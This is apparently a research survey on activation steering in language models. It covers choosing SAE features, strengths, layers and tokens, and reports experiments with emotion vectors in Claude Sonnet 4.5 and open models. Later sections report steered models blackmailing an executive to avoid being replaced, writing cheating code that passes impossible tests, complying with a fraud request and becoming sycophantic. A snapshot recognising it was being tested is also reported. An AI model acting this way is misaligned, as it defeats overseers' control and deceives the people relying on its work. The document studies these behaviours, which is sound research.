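Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Even with their original Neuronpedia labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so simpler labels were not the only reason for the improvement. Features that closely match a human category seem to steer better, though a close match doesn't guarantee an effect.

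The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, since LoRA had to learn concepts from the original list, while the new method could use the concepts that best matched its features. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The judge also made mistakes that lowered the new method's score. In one case, a feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for including the concept. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the result may depend on the model or its dictionary.

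Together, the two studies suggest that SAEs contain much better steering features than *AXBENCH* found, but not that steering with them works better than a good prompt. The reply tested topics such as sports and cooking, so it doesn't show whether forum tags or similar labels could be used to find features for honesty or anger.

The measured gain from an intervention depends on the quality of the prompt in other comparisons as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reanalyses published results for a sentiment task on Gemma 2 2B. The intervention raised the F1 score by 37.2 points (from 45.3 to 82.5) with the worst of four prompt templates, but by only 3 points (from 86.4 to 89.4) with the best.

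### Training dictionaries whose features steer better

Another approach is to change the dictionary. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, so it is doubtful that each feature corresponds to something real in the model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the training loss. In dictionaries for Pythia 70M, a very small language model, the share of live features that appeared in all three training runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

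Steering success, as scored by an LLM judge, rose from 6.3 per cent with the ordinary dictionary to 13.0 per cent with the new one. But the researchers tested only features with a valid automatic description, which were all 300 in the ordinary dictionary and 185 of 300 in the new one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the new dictionary's rate to 8 per cent. The descriptions also predicted steering better, although the correlation was still weak (0.14, up from 0.06).

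The penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

### Testing published claims with open tools

Most of the famous examples of feature steering come from Anthropic's private models. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce them on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A feature for regret and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story.

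However, many labels were wrong or too vague to be useful. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

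Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, but the researchers couldn't tell them apart by testing words chosen to fit each label. Three features in different layers had identical labels but behaved differently.

Steering was unreliable even when the feature's label seemed right. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and strengthening it further changed the answer to tennis. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength shown. One coffee feature produced coffee at a strength of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6.

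These examples were selected, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. They also show only one continuation per setting, sampled with a fixed random seed. The switch from baseball to soccer could be an accident of sampling, since a small change in the probabilities can change which word the model draws. The evidence about labels is stronger because it comes from activations, which don't depend on sampling. It shows that nobody should rely on a label without testing the feature.

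### Varying the strength and the comparison

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, instead vary the strength, and at each strength they can compare one feature with several features together and with random directions.

One feature in Qwen3 1.7B was active when the model wrote things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so it was labelled an AI self-disclaimer feature. The model gave 96 answers to eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", and the measure was how many of them contained a disclaimer.

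| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature at +500, about a third of the typical activation length, made the model write like a contemplative philosopher instead of producing the extra disclaimers expected from its label. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

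A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. Subtracting it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent and made the model call itself "we" in every answer, while the text stayed coherent. Such features may be rare. A search through 50 features in the Qwen model found no others that changed the style and kept the text coherent. Steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style.

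The grid also shows that testing features one at a time can be misleading. Subtracting any one of three features from the Qwen model at a strength of 500 left its recipes intact, but subtracting all three made it fill some recipes with meaningless codes. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers added random vectors that distorted the activations about as much. The damage therefore depended on the directions, not just on the size of the change. A feature that seems unnecessary when tested alone may be one that other features can replace.

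### Accepting or rejecting a candidate

These results suggest a short procedure for a researcher who wants, say, an anger feature:

1. Collect candidates from angry text and from the words that each feature promotes, and include features with similar directions.
2. Check what activates each candidate, using near misses such as "angle" for "anger" and calm discussions of anger. Reject it as an anger feature if it responds to a string of letters or to almost everything.
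3. Steer with it on neutral prompts, in both directions and at several strengths, with many samples at each. Reject it if the text falls apart before it becomes angry, or if a slightly different strength produces some other trait.
4. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same size. Reject the candidate if they have a similar effect.
5. Compare it with a well-written prompt and a difference of means, using the same questions and judge, and read some of the answers by hand.
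6. Fix the feature and the strength, then test them on new prompts. Accept the feature only for the kinds of prompt on which it works.

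## Setting the layer, the strength and the tokens to steer

After finding a good direction for honesty, a researcher still has to choose how to change the activations, how strongly, at which layers and on which tokens. These choices can matter as much as the direction. In one test described below, an honesty vector gave an honesty score of 38 when the researchers steered only the answer and 75 when they also steered the prompt, with the same layer and strength.

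### Four operations

In these formulas, v is a direction of length 1 and p is the activation's projection onto it, h · v.

Adding a fixed vector: h′ = h + αv

Removing the projection: h′ = h − pv

Setting the projection to a value s: h′ = h + (s − p)v

Keeping the projection at or above a floor τ: h′ = h − min(p − τ, 0)v

The activation (1, 2, 5) from the first section had a projection of 2.2 onto the happiness direction. The table compares it with an activation whose projection is 6.

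| Operation | 2.2 becomes | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor of 4 | 4 | 6 |

Addition is the most popular steering operation, according to Wehner and colleagues. It shifts every token's activation by the same amount, even if the activation is already far enough along the happiness direction. Some researchers then scale the resulting vector back down to a normal length, which reduces the loss of quality.

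Removing a direction is useful for testing whether a model's behavior depends on it, and for trying to suppress a trait. But a projection of zero isn't always neutral. If ordinary text has an average projection of 2 on the happiness direction, setting the projection to zero makes the model's output less happy than usual.

Setting the projection gives every token the same amount of the trait, which erases natural variation between tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of this variation by changing only the tokens that look dishonest. A floor also keeps some of it, because it raises only low projections. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling.

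### Keeping a model in its usual range

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor on the projection of activations onto one direction to keep chat models in their usual character. They recorded three models' activations while the models played hundreds of roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while they answered as themselves. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for ordinary answers to get the direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. Projections onto it fell during conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Harmful answers were more common when the projection was low.

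The researchers call their method activation capping, although it sets a minimum. Of the four thresholds they tried, the 25th percentile of the projections in their data gave the best balance of safety and ability. The minimum was useful only when it applied at several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, the models gave nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful responses to prompts that told them to play a harmful character, without losing ability on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts. The threshold is close to the average projection of the models' ordinary answers, so the floor probably nudges many harmless answers too.

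*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in another language fall below the English floor, capping would keep changing them even though nothing was wrong.

### Units of strength

A strength of 10 in one paper may have about the same effect as a strength of 300 in another. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* used the same procedure on two models and needed strengths of 8 to 14 for Llama but 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. The paper attributes most of this gap to different conventions for the length of dictionary vectors. But its formula divides each vector by its length before adding it, so a likelier explanation is that Gemma's activations are longer.

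Activation length also varies within a model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical length in a model with 2 billion parameters was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Stating the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length, ‖h‖, allows for this:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

If the activation has length 100 and the fraction c is 0.05, the researcher adds a vector of length 5. At a layer where activations have length 400, the same fraction would add a vector of length 20, while a raw strength of 5 would be a fraction of 0.0125. If v is at right angles to the activation, a fraction of 0.05 turns the activation by about 3 degrees and barely changes its length. A fraction of 1 would turn it by 45 degrees.

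Papers differ in which activation length they use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own, while Lu and colleagues use the layer's average when they steer by addition. The total strength also depends on how many layers you steer, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Steering ten layers at 0.05 each with similar directions adds up to about 0.5.

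Steering strength can also be measured relative to the gap between the average activations with and without the trait. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that reads images and text towards fear. At the layers used, activations had average lengths of 244 to 391, but the gap between fearful and neutral inputs was only 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the activations would have been about seven times the size of the gap, so the study measured strength as a multiple of the gap.

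Scaling strengths to the activation length makes them comparable in size, but equal fractions can still have different effects. *Look Before You Steer* set its strengths as multiples of the activation length, and the text still became incoherent at layer 24.

### How the effect changes with strength

As the strength rises from zero, the text usually changes little at first, then shows the trait, and finally becomes repetitive or meaningless. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern mathematically for a simplified model and tests eleven real ones.

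In their theory, as steering strength increases, most words related to the target first become more likely, then less likely as a few words take up most of the probability. The chance that the output shows the concept follows an S-shaped curve. The curve starts flat partly because the output is sampled. If steering raises the probability of "delighted" from 0.0001 to 0.001, the word is ten times as likely but will still almost never appear.

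At small strengths, steering increases the model's error in predicting ordinary text in proportion to the square of the strength. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage, which favours gentle steering. The proof of this assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, so that any change could only make it worse. But in tests on real models, the error on a million tokens of web text also rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

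At very large strengths, the added vector so far outweighs everything else that the output stops depending on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at a raw strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

A judge might accept a string of such words as joyful, which would keep the S-shaped curve high. Scores for how well an answer expresses a trait, however, tend to rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores peaked at moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Stronger steering within this range lowered the trait score for most personas, but a few traits, mostly matters of style or formatting, benefited from it.

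### Choosing a setting

Since the trait and the damage follow different curves, researchers need to score both. Here is a made-up set of scores for happiness, out of 100:

| Strength (fraction of length) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 20 | 28 | 61 | 74 | 40 |
| Coherence | 95 | 95 | 92 | 83 | 30 |

Herbster and colleagues choose the setting with the highest trait score that keeps at least 90 per cent of the normal coherence. Here the minimum coherence is 85.5, so the best setting under this rule is 0.05, even though 0.08 gives happier text. The 90 per cent threshold is a judgement about how much loss of coherence is acceptable, and a developer of a medical assistant might want a higher one.

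The best-scoring setting may have scored well partly by luck, so researchers should test it on prompts they did not use to choose it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer, then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering any of three ability scores by more than a fixed limit. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

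The settings shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose them and 12.4 points on new questions. They were less reliable at staying within the limits on damage. With 1 point of loss allowed, 23 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With 3 points allowed, 40 of 55 did both. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be due to small samples, because a setting passed only if a larger loss was unlikely given the data.

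Raj chose the settings using multiple-choice questions, but those settings didn't always work on written answers. For example, steering either toward or away from hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score. A developer who wants a cheerful writing assistant should therefore choose the strength by scoring written answers.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by steering at each one in turn and comparing the scores, which is called a sweep. The best strength depends on the layer, so a full sweep tests every combination of layer and strength. Raj saved about half the work by trying every layer at one positive and one negative strength, then testing more strengths only at the nine layers around the best one.

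Three of Raj's models have 32 layers, and their best layers were near the middle: 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the best were later, at 17 to 19. Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B and got the best results at layer 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion. Beyond layer 30, adding the compassion vector at high strength severely damaged the text.

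A plausible reason that steering works best in middle layers is that early layers do not yet represent the text's meaning, while late layers leave little computation for the change to influence. But comparing layers at the same raw strength can be misleading. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that activation length grows with depth in Gemma 2 2B, so the same strength is relatively larger in early layers. An early layer may do badly only because the steering was too strong.

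The best layer for steering may also differ from the one where researchers found the direction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) took features from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, but got better results by adding them at layer 33.

### Spreading the strength over layers

Steering at one layer gives later layers a chance to undo the change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives this as a reason to steer several layers in a row. The strength then has to be divided between them, and Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used a bell curve:

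αₗ = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here αₗ is the strength at layer l, μ is the layer where the strength peaks, and σ sets how gradually it falls off on either side. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. Each layer has its own honesty direction, which is a principal component computed from contrast pairs.

The method was tested on MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples that elicits a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to say something else. Higher scores below mean more honesty.

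| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

The bell curve beat the best single layer in six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral, where a single layer was clearly better. In two Qwen models, steering one layer made the model less honest than no steering.

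The comparison with a single layer may favour the bell curve because the strengths in the example above add up to about 10 by the formula, while the single-layer search on Llama 3.1 8B tried only 0.5, 1 and 2. A fairer test keeps the total strength fixed and changes only how it is spread across layers. Góral and colleagues ran this test on two models, using a random spread, an equal share for every layer, and a "box" that divided the total equally among neighbouring layers around the best single one.

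| Model | Box | Random | Uniform | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 27.6 | 24.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.2 | 33.9 |

So how the strength is spread matters, at least in Llama. In Qwen, the bell curve scored only 2.7 points higher than the uniform spread. The researchers tuned the curve's centre and width on a quarter of MASK but reported scores on the whole benchmark, which gives the curve a small advantage over the untuned spreads. They also reported no coherence scores, so we can't tell how much the steering damaged the text.

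The box did worse than no steering, which is surprising because Lu and colleagues succeeded with 8 or 16 neighbouring layers. The different steering operations may explain this. Fixed additions accumulate from layer to layer, and a box concentrates them. A floor adds only enough to bring the projection up to a minimum, so once one layer has raised it, the next adds little unless the model has lowered it again.

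### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

To test which tokens to steer, Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or be dismissive. Without steering, it scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion, compared with 93 and 81 under well-meaning prompts.

| Operation | Honesty: all tokens | Honesty: answer only | Compassion: all tokens | Compassion: answer only |
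|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
| Set low projections to a target | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| Reflect low projections across a boundary | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |

Steering both the prompt and the answer worked better every time than steering the answer alone, by a wide margin for honesty, but it usually lowered coherence by a few points. For example, adding the honesty vector to all tokens gave a coherence score of 89, compared with 91 when adding it only to the answer.

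When a researcher steers only the answer, the model still attends to unchanged activations from the prompt, including those for the instruction to deceive. The gap might therefore be smaller with a harmless prompt. The experiment has no condition that steers only the prompt, so we don't know how much steering the answer tokens contributed. Turner and colleagues steered models by adding vectors only at the beginning of the prompt, so prompt-only steering can work.

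Another option is to steer only the start of the answer, which then influences the rest. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes "prefix steering", which uses a constant strength for the first few positions and zero afterwards. It also describes schedules that reduce the strength gradually. An exponential schedule with a time constant of 10 tokens, for instance, reduces the strength to about 37 per cent of its starting value after 10 tokens and 5 per cent after 30.

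### Recovery partway through an answer

A large model sometimes returns to the user's question while the steering is still on. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models questions such as how to calculate a probability, while adding a sparse feature for an unrelated topic to every token of the answer. With a feature for body positions added, Llama 3.3 70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability.

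Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way and improved its answer 3.8 per cent of the time, while the four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. Recovery was most common at medium steering strengths, which pushed the answer off topic without making it incoherent. Only one of the models was this large, so size may not explain the difference.

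A steered model can recover without detecting the added vector, because its earlier output is part of its input. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening of a steered answer, the copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

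When a steered model corrects itself, reading its own relevant text may not fully explain why it then stays on topic. Under steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no help, 30.4 when they continued from relevant text written by an unsteered model, and 54.5 when they followed the model's own correction. So recent relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the model that resists the steering, or simply from the correction being a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text.

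When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself wandering off topic, the rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. A developer who combines steering with a similar instruction might accidentally weaken the steering. Recovery may be rarer when steering for happiness or anger, because an angry explanation of probability is still on topic, but the experiment did not test emotions.

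## Steering happiness, anger, calm and desperation

Most of the emotion experiments so far tested whether steered text sounded happy or angry. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also tested how steering affected the choices and actions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a small amount of a "desperate" vector made the model much more likely to cheat on programming tasks, and made an early version of it much more likely to blackmail somebody in a test scenario. Adding a "calm" vector made both behaviors less likely, but also made the model more sycophantic.

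### From stories to 171 vectors

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "smug" and "grief-stricken". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 paragraph-long stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey nervousness through details like sweaty palms or pacing.

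They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion e, they averaged over its 1,200 stories to get mₑ, and subtracted the average over all the emotions, m̄:

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

These vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues, found the principal components that together explain half of the variance in those activations, and removed those components from each vector.

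Suppose there are only two emotions, and an activation has three numbers, which track storytelling, pleasantness and sentence length. If the mean activations are (4, 3, 1) for happy and (4, −1, 3) for angry, their average is (4, 1, 2). Subtracting it from the happy mean gives a happy vector of (0, 2, −1). This removes storytelling, but adding the vector would still shorten the model's sentences. If the neutral dialogues vary mainly in sentence length, removing that component leaves (0, 2, 0).

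The study compares each emotion with other emotions rather than with neutral text. Most of the 171 emotion words name unpleasant states, so a projection of zero doesn't mean a neutral mood. Most of the study's results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Checking that the vectors follow meaning

In one test, the researchers wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a user saying their dog has just died. They measured each emotion vector's activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was preparing a sympathetic reply.

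A second test changed a number and kept the wording almost constant. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising the dose to a dangerous level increased the projection onto "afraid" and reduced the projection onto "calm". In another version, where the user feels great and asks for more, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in later layers. That message contains no frightening words, so the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

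The arrangement of the vectors also resembles how people rate emotions. The first principal component, which explains 26 per cent of the variance, runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a scale psychologists call valence. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it correlates with the human ratings at 0.81. The second component explains 15 per cent of the variance and roughly follows arousal, or how intense an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because much simpler models of word meaning might give the same arrangement.

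At each token, the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, whoever it belongs to. The researchers also looked for a direction that would track a speaker's mood throughout a conversation, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. They trained a classifier that did well on held-out examples from the same dataset, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. They therefore found no good evidence that the model keeps a lasting mood in its activations, though it can still retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant.

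Dialogues also yielded vectors for the other speaker's emotion, which are nearly at right angles to the vectors for the present speaker's emotion. Adding the "other speaker is angry" vector made Claude apologise, and adding the "other speaker is afraid" vector made it offer reassurance. A researcher who recorded activations on the wrong speaker's turn could therefore get an "anger" vector that makes a model apologetic.

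### Effects on preferences

To measure Claude's preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from helpful and sociable to boring, unsafe and misaligned. They asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

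Projections onto many emotion vectors as the model read an activity's description predicted the activity's rating. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test for causation, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations on the descriptions of half the activities and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

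In the standard Elo system, the model would pick an activity that leads by R points with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

If two activities start with equal scores, a gain of 212 points raises the chance of picking the steered one from 50 to 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 points lowers it to 15 per cent. Across the 35 emotions tested, the better a vector's projection predicted the original preferences, the more steering with it shifted them in the same direction (r = 0.85).

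The steering strength here was 0.5, or half the typical activation length, which is large enough to interfere with the model's reading of the prompt. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, it still refused with "blissful" at 0.1. At 0.3 it agreed to help and called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may come from the model losing track of what the activity was. Claude's compliance at 0.3 resembles the effect of the 2023 happiness vector on Llama 2. Its refusal at 0.1 suggests that weaker happiness steering may leave refusals intact, though this is a single example.

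Preferences mostly followed valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is. An LLM judge's pleasantness rating for each emotion had a correlation of 0.76 with how well that emotion's vector predicted preference.

### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The first email session begins minutes before the deadline, and the model has a private scratchpad for planning.

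Even without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model noted how little time was left and decided on blackmail. It had also been active earlier, when the model read the executive's panicked message asking a colleague to keep the affair quiet. Across six versions of the scenario, each run 50 times, the model chose blackmail more often in the versions where "desperate" was more active and "calm" less active.

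The researchers then steered throughout the test. These are the results for one scenario at a strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

These effects are large, given that the vector was only a tenth as strong as the one in the preference test. They are consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that a feature for acting out of desperation led Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail. With "calm" subtracted, the model's output became openly panicked: "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

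The scenario is contrived. It gives the model a threat, a secret and a deadline, along with instructions to consider what the situation means for its own goals. The researchers had to use an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised too often that it was in a test and never blackmailed anyone. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would resort to blackmail. The changes under steering are better evidence of what steering does, because the scenario stayed the same.

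### Why one scale of mood is not enough

A single scale from bad moods to good ones, on which worse moods lead to worse conduct, explains only some of these results. Desperation and calm fit it, but other emotions don't. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, although they are at opposite ends of the scale. Subtracting "nervous" should have improved the mood and reduced blackmail, but blackmail increased.

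Adding a second scale for arousal doesn't explain how steering affects blackmail either. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, but subtracting the desperation direction made blackmail rarer, while subtracting the nervousness direction made it more common.

The transcripts suggest that each vector produces the behaviour people associate with its emotion. Desperate characters take extreme measures, and nervous ones hesitate. When steered to be less nervous, the model wrote confidently and expressed few moral reservations, at one point calling its use of the secret "strategic excellence". Sadness may reduce blackmail because sad characters often give up.

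The happy and sad results could also come from general disruption rather than emotion. To blackmail someone, the model has to identify the affair, connect it to the replacement and write a threat, and any strong steering could disrupt those steps. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

Steering toward anger made blackmail more common up to a strength of about 0.025 and less common beyond that. At 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength often had the same result. Revealing the affair doesn't count as blackmail, so a researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate might conclude that strong anger makes the model safer.

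### Cheating on impossible tests

The second conduct test used seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. Such cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

Increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The same change for the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65 to about 10 per cent. Both comparisons are between models steered in opposite directions, so the change from unsteered behaviour is smaller.

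In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. Most of the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could use the shortcut of multiplying the list's length by the average of its first and last entries. One steered solution checked only the first ten entries for even spacing before using the shortcut. If the list were the numbers from 0 to 19 with 999 in place of 10, it would pass this check, and the shortcut would give 20 × 9.5 = 190 instead of the correct sum, 1,179.

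Without steering, the model cheated on this task in 30 per cent of runs. It cheated in every run when the researchers added "desperate" or subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.05, and in none when they subtracted "desperate" or added "calm".

Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" both caused the model to cheat, but the resulting text differed in tone. When "calm" was subtracted, the text included capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. The reasoning on the same task looked composed and methodical when "desperate" was added, so a reader would see the shortcut but no sign of desperation. Checking a model's tone is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of pressure.

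For this reason, the researchers suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, and reviewing its output more closely when the "desperate" vector becomes more active. In an unsteered run, that vector became more active after each failed test and less active once the model's cheat had passed the tests. The researchers also warn against training models simply not to express negative emotions, because this might teach them to hide whatever still affects their behaviour. The study did not test either idea.

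### Warmth, calm and sycophancy

Adding calm seemed to make the model safer in these two tests, but in the sycophancy test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to go along with a user's unlikely claims. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed testing the claim by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. Adding "loving" at 0.1 made Claude call the paintings a gift and encourage the user to paint joy and healing instead. Subtracting "loving" made it reject the claim more bluntly. Subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and insist that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

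A developer can't remove sycophancy here just by choosing the right amount of warmth, because less sycophancy comes with more harshness. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training might reduce sycophancy without adding harshness, so that a model disagrees honestly but kindly.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't steer Claude, so three replications used open models instead. They reproduced the vectors' meanings much better than the effects of steering.

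In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories. The vectors gave the intended emotion the highest score for 9 of the 12 messages. They also predicted preferences about as well as in Claude, with a correlation of −0.71 for "hostile".

Steering barely changed preferences, and the small changes were mostly the opposite of what was expected. Adding "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 emotions shifted ratings in the expected direction. Across emotions, the correlation between prediction and steering effect was −0.96, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong counts the −0.96 correlation as a pass on one check because the threshold ignored the sign.

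Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions making Llama reject unpleasant and unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average. In an earlier, smaller run without the unsafe and misaligned activities, all ten emotions tested had effects in the expected direction.

The small effect can't be due mainly to Llama's narrower range of ratings, which is Hong's explanation. Llama's range was about half as wide as Claude's, but its shift from the positive vector was about 46 times smaller. The choice of layer may matter more. Hong steered only layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers and found strong effects on preferences only in those layers.

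*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, used 171,000 stories written by a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The first principal component again followed valence, at every layer tested. The second component separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from serene and nostalgic ones, which is not quite the same as arousal.

*Gemotions* also includes a version of the blackmail test, with 100 runs per condition and steering applied at layer 40 of 60 at the same strength of 0.05.

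| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5, early snapshot | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 89% |
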